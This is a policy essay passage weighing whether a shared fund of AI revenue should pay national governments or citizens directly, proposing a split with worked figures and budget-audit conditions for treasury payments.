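Many governments would refuse to sign a treaty that let a foreign body distribute money to their citizens. India and China, for example, would be very unlikely to accept an international agency running its own payment system on their territory. American proposals for national AI funds avoid this problem because a government needs no other state's permission to pay its own people.

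A government that gives something up in return for its share will want to control the money. If it agrees to close its AI programme but the payments go directly to its citizens, its ministers lose the programme and get no revenue. They may then refuse to join the agreement, even if joining would be good for the country.

There is a principled case for paying governments as well. Citizens can vote out an elected government but not the managers of a global fund. Conditions imposed only on poor countries' shares would be hard to defend. Someone would also have to decide which governments were too corrupt to trust, and powerful states could use that decision against their rivals.

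These arguments are weak when a government does not answer to its people. If the reason for sharing AI revenue is that every person has a claim to it, a dictator has no right to collect the money and keep it. O'Keefe and colleagues want whoever distributes a windfall to use the money effectively, resist improper influence, have political legitimacy and be acceptable to AI companies. Paying governments may be legitimate but leave the money open to improper influence, while paying people directly may reduce that influence but lack legitimacy.

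One compromise is to pay a fixed part of every country's share directly to its people and the rest to its government. If a $500 billion annual pot were shared equally per person and a third were paid directly, everyone would get about $20 a year, and the government of a country of 20 million people would get $813 million. The same rule would apply in Switzerland and Chad, so poor countries would have less reason to see direct payments as an insult. Governments could run the payments themselves if independent auditors could check that the money arrived.

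The treasury's part could depend on publishing a full budget and letting auditors examine it. If a government refused, the fund could hold the money in the country's name instead of giving it to other states. But these savings could become dangerous, because anyone who seized the capital city and promised to publish a budget would have a claim to them. After ten years at 3%, the country of 20 million would have about $9.3 billion in savings, more than half its yearly income if its income per person were average for a low-income country. The fund should therefore release the savings gradually, and it could add some of them to the direct payments during the dispute.

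Some governments would still reject any direct payments to their people. Withholding all the money would leave those people with nothing, while paying the treasury without conditions would reward the refusal. Paying the treasury seems acceptable when a government is democratic and keeps honest accounts, since voters can demand a dividend if they want one. If a government steals most of what it receives, paying even half of its people directly would probably do more good than sending the full amount to its treasury.
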